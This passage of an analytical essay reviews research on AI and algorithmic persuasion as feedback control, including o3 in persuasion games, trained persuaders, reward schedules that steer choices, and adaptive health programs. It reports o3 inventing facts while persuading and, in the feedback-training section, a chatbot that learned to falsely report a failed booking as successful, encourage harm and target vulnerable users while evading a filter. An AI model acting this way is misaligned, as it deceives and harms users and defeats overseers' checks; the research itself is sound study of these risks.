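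| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | people | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

### How o3 won without asking

o3 asked human targets almost nothing in hidden games and still won about half of them. To see whether it had nevertheless chosen the right facts, Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have done after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2 percent of the time. The figure for human persuaders was also 2 percent, although people had won 29 percent of hidden games against the real bot. They could evidently plan around a target's beliefs when they had to, but mostly didn't when the target was a person.

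A persuader has less need to question people than the bot, because people volunteer what they want and what they don't know. This can't be the main explanation, though, because a persuader who used such hints to pick the right facts would have convinced the bot too.

Ties seem to matter more. When two proposals scored equally, the bot always kept its earlier favorite, but a person could give way to the persuader without apparently losing anything. In the second experiment, targets made the same choice as the bot in 61 percent of games. In 20 percent they made a different choice that looked equally good on the information they had, and in 19 percent they made one that was actually better for them. They almost never did worse than the bot. Together with the win rates, these figures imply that the persuader won nearly all the games in which the target and the bot disagreed. So most wins left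 the target no worse off by the assigned values, and in about half of them the target may have given way mostly out of courtesy. These wins show persuasion, but they are weak evidence of an ability to manipulate people against their interests.

The published dialogues suggest that a persuader might also succeed by adding claims of its own. In a game about school lunches, o3 told a target that large menus lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays. In one about ocean energy, it said that 2 percent of project revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. Neither claim is in the game's list of facts. The bot would have ignored such details, but a person could reasonably treat them as evidence.

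Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, which would fit the results on fact-heavy persuasion. Their own analysis gives little support to this explanation. In the second experiment, o3 kept its advantage after they adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed, and longer messages were associated with less success. However, they counted only the nine facts in the game, not anything o3 invented.

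### Did feedback do the work?

Moore and colleagues report that o3 changed its behavior less than people did between hidden and revealed games, as we might expect from a persuader that has no model of the target and so behaves in much the same way whatever it knows. But o3's behavior did change. Against the bot, it disclosed 5.3 facts in hidden games and 4.0 in revealed ones, while people's disclosures barely changed. Against people with assigned values, it asked 0.4 questions in hidden games and 2.2 in revealed ones, where it already had the answers. A persuader trying to fill gaps in its knowledge would have asked more in the hidden games.

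The human experiments suggest that a persuader can succeed without an accurate model of the person. They don't show that o3 succeeded by using feedback instead, because it saw every reply in every game and no condition gave targets a fixed series of messages for comparison.

Two of the school-lunch dialogues show how little we can infer from the exchange of replies. In one, the target said they preferred a rival proposal, and began to waver after o3 criticized it. The target then asked about the third option, o3 criticized that too, and the target agreed to o3's choice. Here o3 appears to use each reply as feedback. In the other dialogue, o3 also answered each objection but kept returning to the claim that a smaller menu would serve every student, and the target never agreed. It may have won the first game because it used the replies well, or that target might have accepted the same points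 in any order.

o3 also had plenty of population knowledge, if Moore and colleagues are right that it relies on learned associations. Like the salesperson who mentions the guarantee out of habit, it didn't need to know why a remark works on this person, but it did need to have learned that such remarks often work.

### Training persuaders to track beliefs

Other researchers have found that persuaders do better when they track what the listener thinks. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained two small language models to argue for a claim over three turns. The persuader first listed likely objections. At each turn, a separate predictor used the conversation to estimate how strongly the listener agreed with each objection. The persuader received these estimates before writing its next argument.

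With ordinary training by trial and error, the two persuaders moved listeners by 14.6 and 21.8 points on a 100-point scale. With the objections and estimates added, the shifts were 17.5 and 24.4 points. Ordinary training alone put the first persuader 16 percent ahead of the much larger GPT-4o. With the additions, its lead was 39 percent, the figure Han and colleagues emphasize.

All the listeners in these comparisons were language models, and the benefit of tracking depended on the model. For the first persuader, tracking added 4.5 points with the listener used in training and 5.8 with an unfamiliar one, but subtracted 1.6 with another unfamiliar listener. Evidently, a model of the listener's mind can make a persuader less effective when it doesn't fit the listener.

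The predictor estimates the listener's current state rather than forecasting a response. This gives the controller a better reading, so the predictor's success would support the feedback model more directly than o3's does. But this comparison added the list of objections at the same time as the predictor, and the list may have helped just by giving the persuader more to talk about. Without it, the persuader tended to repeat itself.

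*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the listener's beliefs only during training. Each simulated listener had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm conviction or a dislike of pressure. After every reply, the researchers asked a temporary copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open than before. They rewarded the persuader when the probability of "yes" rose, and gave a separate reward based on how the conversation ended.

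The persuader trained this way won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios. The best version trained without the belief reward reached 35.8 percent. A version rewarded only for changes in belief reached 19.2 percent, because it often made listeners receptive without securing a commitment.

The persuader never saw the belief readings, in training or in the tests. They only shaped its habits, and the habit it learned was the opposite of o3's. About 80 percent of its opening messages asked about the listener's concerns, and it made its proposals later.

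Liu and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they present this pattern as something the model learned without explicit instruction. Every persuader's prompt included the advice "Diagnose first", and part of the final reward was for asking about concerns before arguing. The simulated listeners also had instructions to resist repeated or generic arguments. In this setting, working out the person's concerns is bound to help. It helped much less with real people, as the poor results of deep canvassing showed.

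A third project, *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), compared two ways of using a listener's replies, testing them on 1,000 simulated people, each with a detailed personal history. One method inferred the listener's beliefs and desires and planned from them. The other estimated the listener's current stance and updated its arguments accordingly, which is closer to reading an error signal. A baseline method replied without doing either.

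| Model playing the listener | Simply replying | Planning from beliefs and desires | Updating from estimated stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing feedback with inferring what the listener believes and wants, and on this benchmark feedback did better with all three listeners. The evidence is limited because Zhuang and colleagues adapted two existing methods that may differ in other ways, and because the model that played the listener also judged success.

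The argument that knowing a person's beliefs and desires may not be enough to persuade them is convincing. Suppose two people find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person but wouldn't help the second. A persuader who had correctly inferred what both people believed and wanted still wouldn't know which offer to make to whom, though either person might explain what was wrong with an offer after hearing it.

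None of the gains in these three projects came from persuading real people. Careful tracking may help more with simulated listeners than with real ones. Similarly, Doudkin and colleagues' simulated participants changed their views when real participants barely did.

### Newer tests of planning

OpenAI has released stronger models since o3, so we can't treat o3's 6 percent in hidden games as a limit on current systems. Later research suggests that at least part of the weakness is gone.

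In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give simulated characters particular beliefs by acting instead of talking. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally wrongly believe that an object was still in the kitchen, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out, and then move it. Harder tasks required creating several beliefs at once, or a belief about someone else's belief.

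GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, who had first passed two simple screening tasks. People were more consistent across settings, such as a hospital or a hotel. Both models and people were less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a false belief were about a sixth of its odds of creating a true one.

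These tasks resemble MindGames' revealed games more than its hidden ones. The characters do only what the model directs and believe what they see, so a model that follows the rules can work out everyone's beliefs without asking. GPT-5's success shows that a language model can plan several steps to change a belief, but not that it would find out what a reticent person thinks before speaking.

Models can infer beliefs better than they act on them. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests the steps from understanding who knows what to carrying out a plan, and reports that models inferred beliefs well but did not plan optimally. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text on a task that required coordinating through nonverbal signals. Telling a model how deeply to reason about its partner's beliefs produced no reliable change in its behavior.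 Most models failed to send coherent signals, and even when the signals were coherent, their partners failed to act on them.

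## Have feedback controllers steered people's behavior outside conversation?

Experiments on conversation have not shown how much persuaders gain from hearing a listener's replies, partly because a persuader has countless possible remarks and only a rough idea of what the listener thinks. Simpler tasks avoid both problems. A program that decides only whether a person's next choice will pay a cent has few possible actions and can record each choice exactly. Researchers can also run the same task with rewards fixed in advance to measure how much the program gains by responding to the person's choices.

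### An adversary that practised on simulated people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reported an early demonstration. In one of its three tasks, participants chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would pay a cent, and participants then learned whether the one they had picked paid. The program was designed to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't reward the target every time.

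Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 earlier participants to predict a person's next choice from their past choices and rewards. They then trained the adversary, the program that places the rewards, on this network because training it on real people would have taken too long. The adversary received credit whenever the simulated person chose the target, and it learned by trial and error where to place the rewards.

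With a new participant, the network tracked the person's choices, and the adversary used the network's current state to place the next rewards. This is closed-loop control but not adaptive control, because the network's model of how people respond stayed fixed and only its record of what this person had done was updated.

The 157 new participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. Simulations suggest how the adversary did this. It typically rewarded the target several times in a row, until the simulated person was choosing it steadily. It then used up the other square's rewards unnoticed, by placing them on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. When the person did try the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. If a simulated person tended to return to the target after one unrewarded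 try of the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they were about to leave it.

The adversary's success depended heavily on having the right model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from the rewards it has produced. Simulated people made the target choice 76.4 percent of the time when facing the adversary trained on them, and Q-learning did so 73.4 percent of the time when facing its own. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the rates fell to 58.1 percent for simulated people and 55.2 percent for Q-learning.

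Both adversaries lost most of their effect after the swap, even though they could still adjust to every choice. Repeated corrections can make up for a wrong gain, but each adversary had learned the wrong tactics from the wrong model and had no way to revise them. An adversary trained on many kinds of learner might have done better.

Another of the tasks used no feedback. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of 350 trials. An adversary chose the order of the shapes using only data from earlier participants, without seeing the current participant's responses. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where the earlier participants had made more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, about 23 percent more than the 9.5 made when the order was random.

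The remaining task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. That amount was tripled, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings began generously, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid as much as 75 percent to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. A different adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap than random repayments did.

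These results show that an algorithm can use the same method to steer people toward quite different goals, but they don't isolate the effect of feedback. Random repayment is a weak baseline, and a fixed plan to repay generously at first and less later might have earned nearly as much. The two-choice task also had no fixed schedule for comparison.

More recently, in *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed adversaries of this kind using even smaller networks, which are easier to interpret. They argue that the adversaries change the behavior a person tends to drift back to, rather than winning one choice at a time. They also report that 36 percent of people resisted, and that people's behavior before the steering began predicted fairly well who would be susceptible (a correlation of −0.60). If this holds up, an adversary could move the average person without forecasting each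 individual's behavior, but could use such forecasts to decide whom to target.

### The choice engineering competition

The two-choice task came from a competition that supplies the missing comparison. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules for the task, with the same limit of 25 rewards on each option. One track was for fixed sequences, and the other was for programs that placed each reward based on the participant's choices so far. Entrants also had to say whether they had used a quantitative model of choice or qualitative principles. Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein then ran the competition with 3,521 online participants.

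The most effective entry was a responsive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It contains no fitted model of the participant. Its designers assumed that people enjoy discovering a pattern and dislike losing it, and they wrote rules to exploit this:

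- At first, every second choice of the target pays. The interval then grows to every third, fourth and fifth choice, and shortens again near the end.
- If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again.
- The other option's rewards mostly go on trials when the participant seems committed to the target. Any left over go at the end.
- After ten choices in a row without a reward, the pattern becomes easier.

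With RaCaS, 262 people chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. The best fixed schedule reached about 65 percent, judging from the differences Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report. Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS beat that schedule by roughly 5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the advantage is probably real.

However, responding to participants was not enough by itself. RaCaS's designers showed that it had beaten every other entry by comparing it with the best fixed schedule, which suggests that no other responsive program did better than that schedule. RaCaS also had a different central idea from the fixed schedules, and the 5 points could come partly from that idea being better. Its pattern does need feedback, because a program can't reward every third choice of the target without counting those choices.

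The matched-script test proposed for conversation would work well here. Researchers could record the rewards that RaCaS placed for one participant and use the same sequence for another. A badly timed cent would look like bad luck to the second participant, whereas a remark meant for somebody else would sound odd in a conversation.

The competition's evidence on psychological models is less clear. *Towards Choice Engineering*, Loewenstein's summary of a talk, concludes that designs built on quantitative models were the most effective, which appears to conflict with RaCaS's victory. The conclusion probably concerns fixed schedules, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organizers' 2023 preprint as covering only that track. Even there, the advantage of models was small. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the team's best fixed schedule used rules of thumb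 and reached about 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner's result.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved 70 percent on almost the same task, using a network that predicted each person's next choice. RaCaS matched that result without making such predictions. The two groups tested different people at different times, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the similar results are good evidence that steering in this task doesn't require predicting the individual.

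Designing RaCaS did require knowledge of people in general. Its designers got the idea while testing their fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic". They then adjusted the program through further laboratory trials. Without having watched people do the task, they would have had little reason to try a pattern.

The steering also cost some participants money. People under RaCaS who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6. The average across everyone was no better than random choice. The loss was about three cents, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed the pattern with more at stake.

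### Health programs that model each participant

Some health researchers apply control engineering more literally. The engineer Daniel Rivera and the health researcher Eric Hekler have worked for years on programs that adjust a person's exercise goals from day to day. Their latest trial, YourMove, enrolled 386 inactive adults for a year (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*).

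YourMove has a conventional setpoint, such as 7,500 or 8,000 steps a day. A smartwatch provides the reading, and participants also answer daily questions about things such as stress and how busy they are. The controller can change the day's step goal and the points a participant earns for reaching it, which are worth up to $50 in total.

The program first needs a model of how each participant responds. BiotechHunter's *The YourMove Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists two weeks of measurement alone, followed by an open-loop experiment, in which the program varies the goals it sets so researchers can estimate each change's effect. They fit each participant's data with a mathematical version of social cognitive theory, a psychological account of how people's confidence, expectations and surroundings affect what they do.

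The controller then uses the fitted model to predict how the participant would respond to different goals and rewards that day. It compares the prediction with what the participant does and uses the difference in later decisions. If a participant stops responding to goals, for example, the controller may offer more points for meeting them.

This is the clearest case of human behavior under engineered feedback control, and it relies on a daily forecast for each person. Kim and colleagues have good reason to forecast individually, because in their earlier work stress, weekends and the weather had different effects on different people's activity, and those effects changed over time. A rule that suits the average participant could be wrong for many of them.

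The forecast is optional, though. *Innovative methods for observing and changing complex health behaviors* notes that controllers for health behavior can be model-free as well as model-based. A simple one could set each day's goal 500 steps above the participant's average for the previous week. The goal would fall after a bad week, and the controller would need no information about whether stress or rain had caused it. Testing YourMove against a rule like this would show what the individual models add.

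The trial compares YourMove with a program whose daily goals and points stay the same. Both groups get a smartwatch, weekly goals and feedback, and can earn the same maximum payment. But only the YourMove group answers the daily questions and uses a separate tool for trying out exercise strategies and judging which ones help. If that group exercises more, the cause could be the controller, the questions or the tool.

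Kim and colleagues planned to finish collecting data in August 2025 and expected results by early 2026. A copy of the registry entry on Syfrah lists their protocol and a modelling paper but no results. So far, YourMove shows that engineers can build such a controller for ordinary people to use in daily life, but not that it works better than a fixed goal.

A related trial has a more natural setpoint. *Healthy Mom Zone Adaptive Intervention With a Novel Control System*, a 2025 protocol, describes a program for managing weight gain in pregnancy. Participants classed as overweight aim to gain between 6.8 and 11.3 kilograms in total. The program starts everyone on the same support, models each woman's energy balance and behavior, and gives more intensive support when her weight leaves the target range. This controller can miss its target in either direction, unlike a persuader who always wants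 more agreement.

One adaptive program, which was not a control-engineering project, does have results, but they were disappointing. *Supplementary Information C*, a set of study summaries, describes a chatbot that learned to adapt its walking messages using step counts and weather. After six months, its users did about 12 more minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise a week than people who were only assessed. The margin of error ran from 34 minutes fewer to 58 minutes more, so the program might have increased exercise considerably or reduced it.

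Even an excellent controller may have too little influence over walking. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* reports that activity programs typically add 496 steps a day to a baseline of about 5,000, and that the strongest add 1,363. Reaching the recommended 8,000 takes about 3,000 more. A controller might make goals and points more effective by timing them better, but it would have to more than double the best previous gain.

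### Learning from one user to the next

A program can also use feedback over a much longer period, learning from some users and applying what it learns to others. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show someone, may respond to a person's latest clicks within minutes, but their developers also retrain them on records from very large numbers of people.

Developers can train chatbots similarly, using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give their replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training on a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received their ratings and was updated to produce more of the replies they rated highly.

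The chatbot developed harmful behaviors within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to dislike hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

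The most relevant result comes from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and normal advice to everyone else.

Each of these therapy conversations contained only one reply from the chatbot, so it could not have tried something, seen the reaction and adjusted. It had learned from earlier users which replies tended to win approval when certain hints were present, so it already had an effective reply for a new person with those hints. An outsider might think it had quickly worked out that person's weakness.

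An invented example shows how training across users can produce this without anyone noticing. Suppose that 98 percent of users approve of a frank reply 70 percent of the time and a flattering one 50 percent of the time. The other 2 percent approve of frankness 30 percent of the time and flattery 90 percent. If the chatbot is frank with everyone, its overall approval rate is

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 69.2 percent

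If it flatters only the small group, the rate becomes

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 70.4 percent

A developer watching the overall rate would see it rise by barely 1 point. But 100,000 conversations would include about 2,000 with the vulnerable group, enough to reveal a 60-point difference in how they respond to flattery. The training process can therefore learn something about a small group that neither the developer nor any single member of the group would notice.

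In control terms, the plant in this slow loop is the whole user population, the action is a new version of the chatbot, and the measurement is the users' ratings. Each pass through the loop takes a round of training.

Williams and colleagues also tried to break the loop by having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. We would expect this when training rewards approval, because blocking one way of getting approval still leaves other ways rewarded.

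The experiment's main weakness is that all the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the users' descriptions, which probably made it easier to detect than it would be in real people. Williams and colleagues accept that much of the feedback was unrepresentative, but argue that a small minority of real users giving such ratings would be enough to produce the same result. They didn't test recommender systems, but note that developers train them with similar methods and for similar commercial reasons.

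### Prior knowledge compared with correction

The table covers the cases in which an algorithm adjusted its actions to people's responses. It includes the chatbot as a feedback loop that acts on users as a group.

| Case | Action | Reading | Model | Result | Non-adaptive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | placing rewards | each choice | network trained on 484 earlier people | 70% target choices | none in the study |
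| Dezfouli and colleagues, trust game | share of money returned | amount invested | network trained on 232 earlier people | earned more than random repayment | random repayment only |
| RaCaS | placing rewards | each choice | no fitted model; rules based on liking for patterns | 69.8% target choices | best fixed schedule, about 65% |
| YourMove | daily step goal and points | step count, daily questions | one fitted to each participant | not yet reported | constant daily goals and points |
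| Williams and colleagues, therapy setting | updating the chatbot | ratings from simulated users | habits learned across users | harmful replies aimed at the vulnerable 2% | the chatbot before training |

The competition gives the most direct estimate of how much correction adds. If people would otherwise choose each option half the time when rewards are equal, the best fixed schedule shifted their choices by about 15 percentage points and RaCaS by about 20. The fixed schedule, which relied only on knowledge of people in general, therefore achieved roughly three-quarters of the effect, and correction during the task added at most about a quarter. The proportion was similar in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, where a static message achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a live exchange. In both comparisons, though, the responsive version differed from the fixed one in more than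 its use of feedback.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the reverse case by swapping opponents, so that the adversary still received feedback but had been trained on the wrong model. Against simulated people, an adversary trained on those simulations gained 26 points over an even split, while one trained on Q-learning gained 8. Training on the wrong model removed about 70 percent of the effect.

These percentages can't be added together as separate contributions, because the usefulness of feedback depends on knowing how people respond. When a participant under RaCaS tries the other option, the program detects only that they have left the target. It suspends the pattern because its designers believed that people would come back to recover it. Without that belief, the designers would have had no reason to choose that response to the same feedback.

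The two-choice task also made this knowledge unusually easy to acquire. On each trial the adversary had only four actions (reward neither square, either one, or both), and it could practise them over hundreds of thousands of training steps on simulated people. A persuader could not practise every possible remark this way.

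## How well can a persuader tell whether a person is moving?

The programs that steered people between two squares could track every choice exactly, because each was a recorded click. A persuader in conversation has to judge from words whether a belief has changed, and "agreement" can refer to three things: the belief itself, the reported belief (the rating a person gives when asked, for example from 0 to 100), and the reply (what they say to the persuader). Someone's actual support for a new school tax may be 40 out of 100, but they might mark 45 on a survey and tell a campaigner at the door "that's a good point". Experimenters usually measure the reported belief, while a persuader normally has only the reply.

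### A loop controls its reading

A feedback loop brings its reading to the setpoint, whatever the reading measures. In the running example, the persuader wants to raise agreement from 30 to 60, pushes by the size of the error, and gains half a point for each unit of push. Suppose only 0.2 points of that gain are a change in belief and the other 0.3 are politeness. After the first push of 30, the persuader reads agreement as 45 from the replies, but belief has risen only to 36. The reading then rises to 52.5 and 56.3 and settles at 60, just as it did before, while belief settles at 42.

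Nothing in the loop's behavior would alert the persuader to this. Integral action can't remove the remaining 18 points, because the measured error it adds up is zero. Taking more readings doesn't help either, since they are all wrong in the same direction. The factory worker who held his thermometer under the cold tap also got a false reading, but he caused it knowingly.

How much it matters whether a person's agreement is sincere depends on what the persuader wants. For a salesperson who needs a signature, polite agreement may be enough if the customer signs before leaving. A campaigner needs the listener's belief to change, because the listener will vote alone.

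A person's reply can be a poor guide to what they then do. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) collected online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. Of the 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper puts the first group at 43 percent, but its own counts give 37 percent.) A persuader who treated "yes" as success would have been wrong about nearly half of these people. Some may have agreed out of politeness, while others may have meant it at the time and reconsidered when they had to give up the money.

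### What noise does to the loop

Even a sincere reply is an imprecise measurement, because people choose words loosely and the persuader may misjudge them. Engineers call these random errors noise and describe their typical size by a standard deviation, s. If s is 15, about two-thirds of readings fall within 15 points of the truth.

Noise enters the loop because the persuader corrects errors that don't exist. Let a = kg, the fraction of the measured error that one correction removes. If the true error is e and the reading of it is off by n, the next error is

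(1 − a)e − an

The first term shrinks the old error, and the second adds a new mistake every turn. Eventually the two balance. If V is the variance of the lasting error, then V = (1 − a)²V + a²s², which gives

V = a·s²/(2 − a)

The square root of V is the typical distance from the target once the loop settles. The table uses s = 15 and the running example's gain of 0.5.

| k | a | Lasting spread around the target | Turns to cut the starting error tenfold |
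|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15 points | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.7 points | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.7 points | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.4 points | 22 |

Without noise, k = 2 would be ideal because it removes the whole error in one turn. With noise, a persuader who corrects strongly overreacts to misreadings, but correcting weakly takes too long. The conversations in the largest persuasion experiments lasted about seven turns. With a = 0.1, almost half of the starting error would remain at the end. The best constant setting for a conversation of that length is about a = 0.3, which typically leaves the person about 7 points from the target.

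Averaging several readings before each correction reduces the noise, but it works no better than making smaller corrections after every reading. Averaging four independent readings halves the noise, from 15 points to 7.5. If the persuader does this before each correction and keeps k at 1, the lasting spread falls from 8.7 to 4.3 points. But each correction then takes four turns, so cutting the starting error tenfold takes 16. A persuader who corrected after every reading with k = 0.3 would get the same spread and cut the error tenfold in about 14 turns.

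Averaging also assumes that the listener's position isn't changing. If the listener drifts back by 3 points a turn, the average of the last four readings is 4.5 points away from the listener's current position. And if the persuader keeps arguing while taking the readings, the older ones don't reflect the effect of the latest arguments.

A better filter accounts for the persuader's own pushes. The standard version, the Kalman filter, predicts where the last push has taken the listener, then estimates a position between that prediction and the new reading, closer to whichever is more reliable. If the gain is known and there is no drift, the persuader can correct the whole estimated error every turn while still using all the earlier readings. The typical miss is then 15/√n points after n turns, or 5.7 points after seven.

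The filter needs a correct prediction, though, and here the persuader believes the gain is 1 when it is 0.5. Suppose the readings are perfect, but the filter is designed for noisy ones and gives each new reading less weight than the one before. The error goes from 30 to 15, 11.3, 9.4 and 8.2. The simple loop, which gives every reading full weight, would have reached 1.9 by then. The filter is slower because it discounts the readings that show its pushes are too weak.

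The claim that a persuader needs no individual forecast holds best when the persuader can read the listener accurately, because they can then correct a wrong guess almost immediately. If the readings are noisy, a persuader who knows how the particular listener responds can do noticeably better. Without that knowledge, the persuader has to accept a less accurate result or a longer conversation.

A persuader who wants as much agreement as possible won't mind overshooting 60, but noise still hides which remarks work. In the running example, a push of 30 raises agreement by 15 points. The persuader sees only the difference between two noisy readings, which has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so about one time in four a successful argument will seem to have lowered agreement. An adaptive controller that didn't allow for the noise would then reverse its approach.

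### How much do answers vary when nobody is persuading?

A noise level of 15 points is an assumption, but surveys that repeat a question suggest it is realistic. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,052 adults who answered questions from a long-running American social survey twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. On questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the correlation between the two occasions was 0.76.

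That correlation implies that about 24 percent of the variance in people's answers doesn't persist for two weeks. If opinions on an issue have a standard deviation of 30 on the 100-point scale, the part that doesn't persist has a standard deviation of 30 × √0.24, or about 15 points. This is only a rough guide to noise in a conversation. It may be too high, because some people will really have changed their minds in two weeks, and someone who answers twice within ten minutes can remember the first answer and repeat it. But a persuader who has to judge from replies must also turn words into a number, which adds error.

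Better questions may not help a persuader much. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*, a trade-press report, describes research on why people change their answers when a survey repeats a question. To test whether respondents were swayed by whatever they had just been thinking about, the researchers showed some of them identical material before both askings. Across five kinds of material, this made almost no difference to how often answers changed. The researchers suggest that part of the instability is "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people answer partly at random even when they have a real preference and the question is clear. If so, a persuader can't remove this noise by asking more skilfully.

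The noise also differs from person to person. Alwin and Krosnick found in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* that older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers, and that answer scales with fuller verbal labels were more reliable than sparsely labelled ones. A persuader who chose k to suit a consistent listener would overreact to an inconsistent one.

Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers is large compared with the effects of many persuasion experiments. In the Hebrew-language study of conversation and fixed text, 18 to 24 percent of answers changed, close to the roughly 20 percent that changed in Park and colleagues' survey without any persuasion. The two studies used different questions and intervals, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a changed answer is weak evidence of persuasion by itself.

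Experimenters deal with noisy readings by averaging over many people, which a persuader talking to one person can't do. GPT-4o's live conversations moved people by about 10 points over seven turns, or roughly 1.4 points a turn. With 15 points of noise in each reading, a single listener would appear to move the wrong way after 47 percent of such turns. Measuring that average effect with a standard error of 0.7 points would take about 900 listeners. A persuader with one listener would therefore have to know beforehand which remarks work, unless the listener reacts much more strongly than average.

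### Asking after every message

Some listeners do react that strongly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs during conversations. Its system, PersuasionTrace, asks participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message from the persuader, and at the end. The persuader, GPT-5, wrote short messages arguing against the side each participant leaned toward, and was allowed to lie.

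The clearest picture of change over time comes from 84 four-turn conversations about one statement, "Social media are making people stupid." Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the participants into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They moved a long way early on, then partly drifted back and levelled off.

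The average shift across these two groups, about 23 points, would describe hardly anybody, so a persuader relying on it would expect too much from half the listeners and too little from the rest. But a shift of 44 points stands out from 15 points of noise, so a persuader who could see the ratings would often know within a turn or two which kind of listener this was. Because the ratings drift back, a persuader who stopped at the first big shift would overestimate the lasting effect.

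These may not be two distinct kinds of people. The algorithm had to form two groups, so it would have split people even if their movement varied smoothly from none to a lot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that finding subtler differences would take more data. The result also rests on one statement, and people may be unusually easy to move on it because few are firmly committed to it.

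Asking for a rating repeatedly can also affect the answers. Someone who has just marked 70 may mark 70 again to seem consistent, which would make the reading steadier but no more accurate. Outside the laboratory, a persuader who asked for a rating out of 100 after every sentence would also seem very odd.

The ratings could still help settle how much a persuader gains from reading a person accurately. GPT-5's published instructions don't mention the ratings, so GPT-5 apparently worked from the conversation alone. Researchers could show the persuader the ratings in a random half of the conversations. If it were no more persuasive with them, poor readings would not be what limits persuaders.

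*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) recorded acceptance differently. Over five turns, an AI encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Afterwards, participants reread the conversation and rated, for each of their own messages, whether they had accepted the persuasion by then. Average acceptance rose over the five turns and did not drift back. This doesn't contradict the drift in PersuasionTrace, because people who know how a conversation ended may remember steadier progress than they made, and hardly anybody objects to healthy eating.

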